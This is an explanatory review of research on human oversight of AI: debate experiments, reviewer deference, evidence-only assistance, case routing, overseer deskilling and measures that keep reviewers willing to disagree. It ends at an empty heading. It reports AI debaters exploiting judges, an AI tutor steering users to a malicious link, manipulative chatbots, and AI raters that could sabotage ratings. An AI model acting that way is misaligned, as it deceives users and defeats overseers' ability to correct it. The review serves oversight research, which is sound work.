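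Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy on the COVID-19 claims because two large effects cancelled out. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Judges therefore caught 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and wrongly overrode 16% of its right ones, which gives a d′ (the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.7. If the debate judges were equally accurate whichever side was right, their 70% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. This suggests that debate made people better at telling the answers apart, not just harder to persuade.

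When a consultant argued against a correct answer, people with mainstream views abandoned that answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptical people. People who accept the scientific consensus may be more willing to defer to something that sounds expert, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Judges who start out unsure

If debate works by stopping people from deferring, it should help unconfident people most, since they are most likely to defer to a single AI. Jones and colleagues found that people who were less sure of their first answer were easier to talk out of it.

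Carro and colleagues compared judges who started with low and high confidence, using three different cut-offs. Those with low confidence gained 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points more from debate. This is their most relevant result for felt inferiority, because they measured confidence before the judges saw any of the AI's arguments. But it is also one of their weakest results, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the margin of error, given the sample size, is more than 10 points in either direction.

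Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Judges can be unsure about supersonic aircraft without thinking an AI knows more than they do, and nobody asked them how they compared themselves with the debaters. People who are unsure may also learn more from any useful information, because they have less reason to stick to their first answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show that debate's advantage over consultancy is larger for unsure people than for confident ones.

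Rahman and colleagues report that judges who began with confidence of 40 or less out of 100 changed 11.8% of their right answers to wrong ones after debate, compared with 40.7% after consultancy. Judges who began above 70 changed 13.1% and 26.7%, respectively. Compared with consultancy, debate therefore reduced harmful switching by about 29 percentage points among the least confident judges and 14 among the most confident.

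That pattern is consistent with debate reducing deference, but the paper does not report whether 29 is significantly more than 14. Each judge also completed several sessions, so the sessions are not fully independent. Unconfident people corrected 61.5% of their wrong answers after debate and 53.6% after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit of debate was that they kept more of their correct answers.

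### AI that argues better than champions

The hardest case for debate is when both sides argue better than any person can. AI may already have reached that level in written conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

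The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a human's, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether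 people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued the other side. An opposing AI could have pointed out inaccurate claims that people missed. The policy questions had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI made people less accurate. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn, which would have removed some of the advantage AI gets from saying more.

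### Does the truth keep its advantage?

Debate could still work if both debaters were far more persuasive than any human, because their skill might cancel out. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system, which chess players use to predict who will win a game. If the two debaters are copies of the same model, the probability that the judge picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

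where E_C is the model's rating when it argues for the right answer and E_I is its rating when it argues for the wrong one. Only the difference matters. If arguing for the right answer is worth 100 points, the judge is right 64% of the time, whether the debaters are novices or better than any champion. If it is worth 200 points, the judge is right 76% of the time.

The main question is whether being right becomes more or less of an advantage as AIs get better at arguing. It became more of an advantage on the questions about stories, but Khan and colleagues warn that this depended on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. A debate about a contract that the judge can consult resembles their experiment, but one about a long chain of expert reasoning may not.

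Other results suggest that being right can give an adviser only a small advantage. In Jones and colleagues' comparison, being right raised human advisers' success by 32 percentage points and the AI's by only 15, though the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. In their first experiment, an AI that argued for wrong answers was slightly more successful than one that argued for right answers (82% against 76%), but this difference was also not significant. None of these advisers faced an opponent, so the results show only how weakly people respond to the truth without another AI's help.

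Training could also teach debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to math questions more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. People have weaknesses too, such as a tendency to be swayed by the number of claims. The effects may cancel out if both debaters exploit such a weakness equally well, but the debater with the wrong answer benefits if the weakness is easier to exploit with invented facts than with real ones.

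It is also unclear whether AIs argue less well for answers they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested which answers models consistently gave to moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate those questions. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended their consistent answers, as supporters of debate would hope. But another model, comparing the arguments directly, rated those for the opposite answers as better. A judge who goes by how well an argument is written might therefore choose the wrong side.

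### When one side is usually right

In these experiments, judges had no reason to favour either side before hearing the arguments. A reviewer at work usually has reason to favour the AI's answer, because it is right much more often than the answer its opponent defends. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a second copy always argues against it. A judge who picks the right side 88% of the time, whichever side that is, has a catch rate of 88% and a false override rate of 12%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 7.3, below the 9 needed to improve accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 880 would be right after the debate, compared with 900 from the AI alone.

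That judge would still catch 88 of the AI's 100 errors, so the debate would be worthwhile if a missed error were at least 1.2 times as harmful as a false override. If the judge were right 59% of the time, as people were after reading Carro and colleagues' debates, a missed error would have to be about 6 times as harmful.

Judges could do better by considering the AI's track record and overruling its own answer only when the case against it is strong. But they would need to know which of the two answers is the AI's own, and a judge who feels outmatched could then simply defer to it. Reviewers who read a written argument for each answer, without a live debate, face the same problem.

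## Designing human oversight of AI systems stronger than the overseer

AI companies use people's judgements of AI answers to train the next system and to decide whether a system is good enough to release. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If overseers defer to the system instead of using their own judgement, training rewards its mistakes along with its right answers.

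Adding overseers doesn't help if they all defer to the AI. Suppose three people each have a 30% chance of misjudging an answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote among them is wrong only about 22% of the time. But if all three just agree with the AI, their vote is wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

In most of the debate experiments described earlier, the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiments didn't test whether people can do better than an AI that is usually right. In practice, an AI normally argues for the answer it has chosen. If the goal is accuracy, a procedure for overseeing such an AI has to give better results than simply accepting its answers.

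### An early success that may not last

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while talking to a chatbot. On tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, they did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who talked to the chatbot more did worse on the factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8).

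Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. A pair working this way can score higher than either would alone, even if no one spots a mistake. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the chatbot is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. The gain over the chatbot alone is the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the share the chatbot gets wrong, here 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the same person adds only 1.5 points.

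The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway, and the reading test showed no such pattern. But any part of the gain that came from people's own knowledge will shrink as AI systems become more knowledgeable.

### Questions that people could not answer alone

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues used subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers tested GPT-3.5 beforehand, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

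People answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its original answers. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot had originally got wrong, or about 38%, and their overall score implies that they also overruled about 18% of its right answers. With an AI this accurate, overruling improves the score only if people correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they overrule its right ones. Here the rate was about twice as high. A company that trained a model on these judgements would reward more than 60% of the model's mistakes.

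Even the 38% overstates how often people overruled the chatbot, because in 20 of the 72 cases it gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working if AI systems become more consistent or are deliberately deceptive.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for each of the two answers, which made its original answer less persuasive to them. Their belief in that answer rose by 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 74% after reading the arguments and 83% without them. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also made people more accurate when the chatbot's original answer was wrong.

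The arguments didn't produce a significant gain overall (73% right with them, 69% without). People who read them became less sure of a chatbot that was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better).

### Why research can strengthen a wrong answer

The obvious remedy is to let overseers look things up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

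People with the list got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by simply deferring to the AI. The list may just have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. On average, this shouldn't happen if people correctly weigh what they find. Suppose a right answer contains no false claims and a wrong answer contains ten claims, one of them false. Someone who checks five of the wrong answer's claims at random has an even chance of finding the false one. If they start out 75% confident and find only true claims, their confidence should rise to 86%. If they find the false claim, it should fall to zero. Across many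 wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 43%.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that the freelancers grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some may also not have noticed when a page contradicted GPT-4, which is an easy mistake to make when reading about surgery for the first time.

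Ten other people did the research without any AI answer, and they got 73% right too. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random, but seeing the AI's answer may help the weakest overseers and hold back the best.

### Evidence without the verdict

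An overseer can use the AI's research without seeing its conclusion. Google DeepMind researchers tested this on a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone.

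Different groups of about 70 people then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. The 45% figure follows from the others in its row.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
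| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people badly when it was wrong. If each rating counts as accepting or rejecting the AI's verdict, the search results and quotations raised d′, a measure of how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, from about 0.9 to about 1.2. The full output raised it only to about 1.0, so the verdict mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI.

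Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This neither misled nor helped people, who were right 64.9% of the time. They had at least twice as much to read as any other group, so some may have ignored the outputs. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

The evidence stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences. On the sentences the AI was least sure of, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score added lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

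### Two candidate answers or many small questions

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because the evidence is usually a web page that anyone can read. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. One group saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. For another group, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine parts, and people helped with the parts where its confidence was low. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

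The table shows how often the answers were right on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence.

| Help | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Compared with no help, only the rise from 43.5% to 60.9% was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as over-reliance, since people took a suggestion from the AI 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. But these people did no worse on such questions than people without help, so the suggestions may have neither improved nor reduced their accuracy. People also tended to choose the first suggestion when the second was right, so the order may matter.

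Splitting worked best on questions that chain several facts together, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event. With splitting, 55% of the final answers to these questions were right, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI alone. Splitting also helped with questions about long stories, but GPT-5-mini handled almost all of those parts itself, so that result shows little about human oversight.

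Splitting the task into smaller questions failed completely on the deception transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them had no chance to catch the deception. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 50% to 8%, though there were only 12 questions. GPT-5-mini sometimes had high confidence in every part, sent no questions to people, and still reached the wrong answer.

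Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting carries less risk of over-reliance because people don't see the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that displayed the model's proposed answer to each part, so the experiment is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Mistakes that reviewers could see

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers caught most of an AI's mistakes. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. The main trial court in Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases each year, and its lawyers spend about four minutes on each. The researchers built an AI assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the stated date of the last payment.

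In a test, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and took 26% less time. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this pattern was not statistically significant. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but rejected most of the assistant's mistakes.

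The assistant's design may have made its mistakes easy to see. It first picks out quotations and tables from the case file, and software confirms that each one appears there. After that check, it writes a recommendation that covers one narrow point and links to the highlighted passage. If it accepts a payment date, the student can open the page and compare the two dates. The freelancers who researched surgery questions rarely had a single page that could settle the question.

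The students also had less reason to feel outmatched than Recchia and colleagues' participants, who were right 55% of the time at the start, while their AI was right 75% of the time. Without help, the students were right 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the requirement, and the assistant 87% to 98%. Worledge and colleagues didn't ask students how they compared themselves with the assistant, and no group saw its recommendations without the quotations. So it is unclear how much the quotations, the training or the students' own ability contributed.

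Quotations prove that the AI didn't invent a passage, but not that it found every passage that matters. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects in which two amounts didn't match, compared with 11 of 18 without it. They caught 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, compared with 13 without it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an assistant of this kind helps most when it can show the reviewer the conflicting facts.

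### Which cases people see

An organisation can also let the AI's answers stand when it is confident and send only the rest to people. The effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = share of cases sent × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, about 15% of the total. A majority vote of several people was right on 71.3% of these, 10.8 percentage points more than the AI. That raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also had the search results and quotations, though some of them had also had practice in earlier rounds. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they tested it, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

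Under this arrangement, people don't review the mistakes that the fact-checker makes with high confidence. It made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences shown to people. People therefore had no chance to overrule more than half of its mistakes, however willing they were to do so.

Xu and colleagues gained far less from the same method. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. On 85 of the 952 test questions, a majority of people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong, so sending just those questions to people would have added almost 9 points. The method sent only 9 of them. GPT-5-mini's low confidence mostly picked out questions that were hard for people too. Its confidence averaged 65% on the 85 questions and 52% on questions that both it and the majority got wrong.

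The deception transcripts are the most relevant to oversight, and there the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. They made up 19% of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. In some transcripts, people noticed an AI steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at recognising suspicious links. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence. Xu and colleagues spotted this pattern afterwards in a small number of cases and haven't tested a routing rule based on it.

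### Overseers who lose practice

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, make oversight harder because the overseer has to judge a stream of actions as well as a final answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents also erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent can generate plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue, so users get tired and approve requests without paying attention. Because the agent does the work, they also lose track of what is happening and get less practice at the task.

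The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If companies train agents on approvals based on such assumptions, this poor oversight could make the agents harder to oversee.

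If people lost skill, their feeling of being outmatched would also become more accurate. People who defer to the AI get less practice, so they become less able to check it and have a better reason to defer the next time.

It is uncertain how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skill. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and much of the research they draw on concerns other kinds of automation or relies on self-reports. The fall in doctors' detection rates after they began using AI in colonoscopies fits the argument, but Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers got better over time. Those fact-checkers had to judge every sentence themselves, and many had no AI help, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions may never do the task at all. To preserve overseers' skill, an organisation could have them do some of the work unaided, though this would use up some of the time the agent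 saves.

### Choosing a design

Hiding the AI's answer from the person checking it gives an organisation a second opinion that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, a person working without it is right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with two possible answers, they agree 62% of the time, and when they do, they are right 89% of the time. In the other 38% of cases, the AI and the person are about equally likely to be right, so a further check is needed. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

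Hiding the answer also takes time and money. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question, and each took about 20 minutes to research, while the Los Angeles court has four minutes for a whole case. The law students would have been slower and less accurate without the assistant's recommendations. It therefore seems sensible to show the answer when a reviewer can check each claim against a source, and to hide it when they can check only some. Overseers may still guess a hidden answer, especially when the question is whether the AI itself is safe.

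The freelancers recorded their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer but did their research afterwards, and that research still drew them towards GPT-4's mistakes. Doing the research first might prevent this, though none of these experiments compared the two orders. Researching first would also mean repeating searches that the AI has already done.

Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict takes fewer resources, but it helps them less when the verdict is right. If the rates in Jain and colleagues' table held for other cases, evidence alone would give higher accuracy than the full output when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as harmful as overruling a right one, evidence alone would be better when the AI was right less than about 97% of the time.

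New overseers probably need more of this help than experienced ones, who may do better without the verdict or without any help at all. An organisation would have to keep measuring overseers' skill to know when to withdraw the help. The organisation could also use Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking method, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first and the AI. This method takes extra labour on every case and more on disputed ones.

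Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about makes sense if people do better than the AI on those cases, which an organisation has to test for each kind of task. To find mistakes the AI is confident about, the organisation could also have people review a random sample of the remaining answers. In Jain and colleagues' data, 100 such answers would contain about eight mistakes, so reviewers would spend most of their time on correct answers, and some of their overrides would be wrong.

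There may eventually be no identifiable group of cases on which people do better than the AI. Sending cases to people would then lower accuracy if they overruled the AI too readily. Jain and colleagues would still keep people involved, partly because an AI that rates other AIs could have its own weaknesses or learn to sabotage the ratings. People can guard against that only if they form their own judgement, so an overseer who always defers would provide no protection.

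## Choosing measures that keep reviewers willing to disagree

Some reviewers are able to spot an AI's mistakes but let them through anyway. An organisation can try to correct what these people believe about themselves and the AI, or it can change the review so that they check more carefully regardless of what they believe. Only the first approach addresses the feeling of inferiority. The second can still help, but probably more with people who are hurried or inattentive than with people who think the AI is cleverer.

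A measure can also make people object more often without making them better at judging when to object. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI broke down and explained advice that drew on several kinds of data. People overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those. The different versions changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. The best evidence therefore covers both the catch rate and the false override rate, but many experiments report only one of them.

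### Practice before the review starts

The most direct way to address people's feeling of being less intelligent than an AI is to show them how good they are at the task. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving people's judgement of their own accuracy. The 241 participants worked without an AI and predicted from eight facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to say why each prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence in it. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. The third practised on 20 cases and were told after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident.

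All three groups predicted incomes more accurately than people who had no such help. Feedback and arguing against one's own prediction also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, though people found the arguing more demanding. Betting didn't have this effect. People without help thought their confidence was more appropriate than the feedback group thought theirs was, even though it matched their accuracy less well.

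Ma and colleagues then gave the feedback session to 57 people before they worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Another 60 people worked with the same AI without the session. The feedback group overruled fewer of the AI's right answers (a lower false override rate), but the groups did not differ significantly in how many of its wrong answers they overruled (the catch rate).

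That is useful, but it isn't what a manager worried about deference wants. Feedback also corrects overconfidence, and overconfident people tend to reject good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found this in a study of 249 people, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. Someone who is worse than the AI will learn that from the feedback and may then defer more. The session also gave people 20 extra practice cases, which probably explains some of the benefit, since the feedback group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's answers.

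As a side effect, feedback made people more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They therefore made more mistakes than the other group when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

Reviewers can also practise judging when to trust the AI, which addresses the other half of the confidence gap. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people saw how confident an AI was and immediately learned whether it had been right. Over 50 trials, they learned to correct for an AI whose confidence was misleading and got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This skill can help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without wrongly overruling more of its correct answers. The researchers expect people to learn more slowly when feedback is delayed or absent, as it is in much real work.

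A practice set should therefore include the AI's typical mistakes, unlike the mammography experiment, which began with ten correct suggestions. Describing those mistakes may also help. Ma and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of how an AI performed on different kinds of case helped people recognise its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

Reviewers probably need to keep getting feedback during the review. *As Confidence Aligns* reports that people's self-confidence drifts less towards the AI's when they find out immediately whether each decision was right.

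The evidence for general training in how thinking goes wrong is weaker, and it comes from people working without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had such training made fewer mistakes diagnosing written cases. In another study, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

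The simplest change to the review itself is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes them form a view and lets the organisation see when they abandon it. But it doesn't persuade them that their answer is as good as the AI's.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, show how easily people give up an answer they have just recorded. Their 348 participants predicted people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone would want to see their speed date again. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from one or more AIs, each right 70% of the time.

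On the income task, people who had answered correctly kept their answer only 49% of the time after seeing a single AI give the wrong one. They kept it more often on the dating (56%) and reoffending (73%) tasks, where some said they didn't want to leave such a decision to a machine. Average accuracy and agreement with the AI on the income task imply a catch rate of about 24% and a false override rate of about 10%. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without doing so.

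Recording a first answer may also do least for the people who most need help, since the least confident students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were the most likely to abandon their own answers. Still, first answers are among the best evidence an organisation can get of whether its reviewers are deferring.

### Pauses, questions and warnings

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a delay or a question, that interrupts people before they accept an answer without thinking. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice, for instance by making people wait for the AI's answer or give their own first. These steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people still followed the AI to wrong answers in cases where they would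 have done better without it. The steps were most helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking.

Later tests of whether forcing works have had conflicting results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before seeing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

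The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel harder. Adding the what-if questions did not help and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a manager shouldn't choose between such measures by asking reviewers which they prefer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) found no clear benefit from requiring more effort. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A second AI monitored the conversation. Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A short warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they did not resist significantly more than people who had no warning. Briefing people beforehand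 didn't clearly help either.

Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits. The chatbot was also steering people at every decision that counted, so the result covers only something like the catch rate. The warnings might also have put people off good recommendations. The successful warning seems to have changed behaviour without changing what people noticed, since they flagged few manipulative messages and reported no greater awareness of them.

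*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing functions failed to protect people's decisions about mental health emergencies from a biased AI. But *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several kinds of support, found that when the AI asked questions, people became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its incorrect ones.

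Interrupting reviewers probably matters less than what they have to think about. A question such as "which date does this figure come from?" directs them to something they can check. Someone who believes the AI knows better can still believe it after a compulsory 30-second wait, because the wait doesn't direct them to anything they can check. Like payment for accuracy, pauses mostly address a lack of effort.

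### Second opinions and objectors

A second opinion can help a reviewer who feels less intelligent than the AI, at least for the case at hand, because learning that someone else also doubts the AI gives them a reason to take their own doubt seriously. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who could ask for a second opinion relied less on the AI when it was wrong, without rejecting more of its right answers. This worked only when they chose to ask and the advisers mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers suggest that people asked more often when the AI was wrong, and that advisers who usually agreed with it rarely talked anyone out of a right answer.

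Disagreement between AIs had a less selective effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority answer of a panel of three AIs.

| Task | Kept a right answer: panel unanimous → one AI dissenting | Switched to the right answer: panel unanimous → one AI dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% → 60% | 90% → 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% → 75% | 54% → 31% |
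| Dating | 32% → 65% | 59% → 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more willing to stand by their answers, whether right or wrong. In these disagreements, people ended up right about half the time with a dissenter and slightly more often without one. The comparison is somewhat biased against dissent because the researchers didn't control when it occurred. AIs split more often on hard cases, where their majority is less reliable and people have good reason to hesitate.

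This kind of dissent is informative only because it is selective. Someone told to oppose every answer would object to right answers as often as wrong ones. Debate with an assigned opponent can still expose a flaw, but the reviewer has to judge the opponent's argument, because the objection alone is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

On the income task, people with advice from three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with advice from one, but five AIs didn't improve accuracy further. When a panel of five split three to two, seeing its advice didn't make people significantly more accurate on any task.

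Tsuchiya and Baba also asked people afterwards whether the AI had felt more intelligent than they were, which few other researchers have done. On a scale from 0 to 6, agreement averaged about 2.7 for dating and between 3.5 and 4.0 for income. People who agreed more strongly tended to switch to the AI's answer more often, but the correlation was significant in only two of the nine groups (0.48 and 0.43), both with several AIs. The paper's text and results table list different income groups as one of these two. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed weaker correlations, but its results aren't evidence that feeling less intelligent than an AI accounts for most of people's deference to it.

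### Showing how confident the AI is

Reviewers are more willing to disagree with an AI when it expresses doubt, and less willing when it sounds sure. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects with 184 people and 20 difficult logic puzzles. People chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

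The AI was right on half of the puzzles, about twice as often as people in a pilot study. Its confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with a helpful label, but by only 2 points after advice with a misleading one.

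Fregosi and colleagues used two ratios to describe the mistakes. The first is how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. It was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. The second covers cases where people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and divides how often they rejected the advice by how often they accepted it. It was 0.53 for high confidence and 5.96 for low, so people mostly rejected right advice when it came with low confidence.

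High-confidence advice lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate, and low-confidence advice raised both. Participants also rated the high-confidence advice as more useful. But they all saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

This experiment compared good labels with bad ones, but didn't test either against having no labels. Ma and colleagues did compare labels with no labels, in a study of 94 people predicting incomes. Those who saw the AI's confidence overruled more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were no more accurate overall. Seeing the AI's confidence seems to have made them warier of its answers in general.

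Accurate confidence labels can still hide mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 900 answers with high confidence, of which 95% are right, and 100 with low confidence, of which 60% are right. The labels are informative, but 45 of the AI's 85 mistakes are labelled "high". If reviewers relax whenever they see that label, they will miss more than half of the errors. Before showing confidence to reviewers, an organisation should find out how many of the AI's errors are labelled high confidence, and include some of those errors in the practice set.

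### Shortening the AI's reasoning

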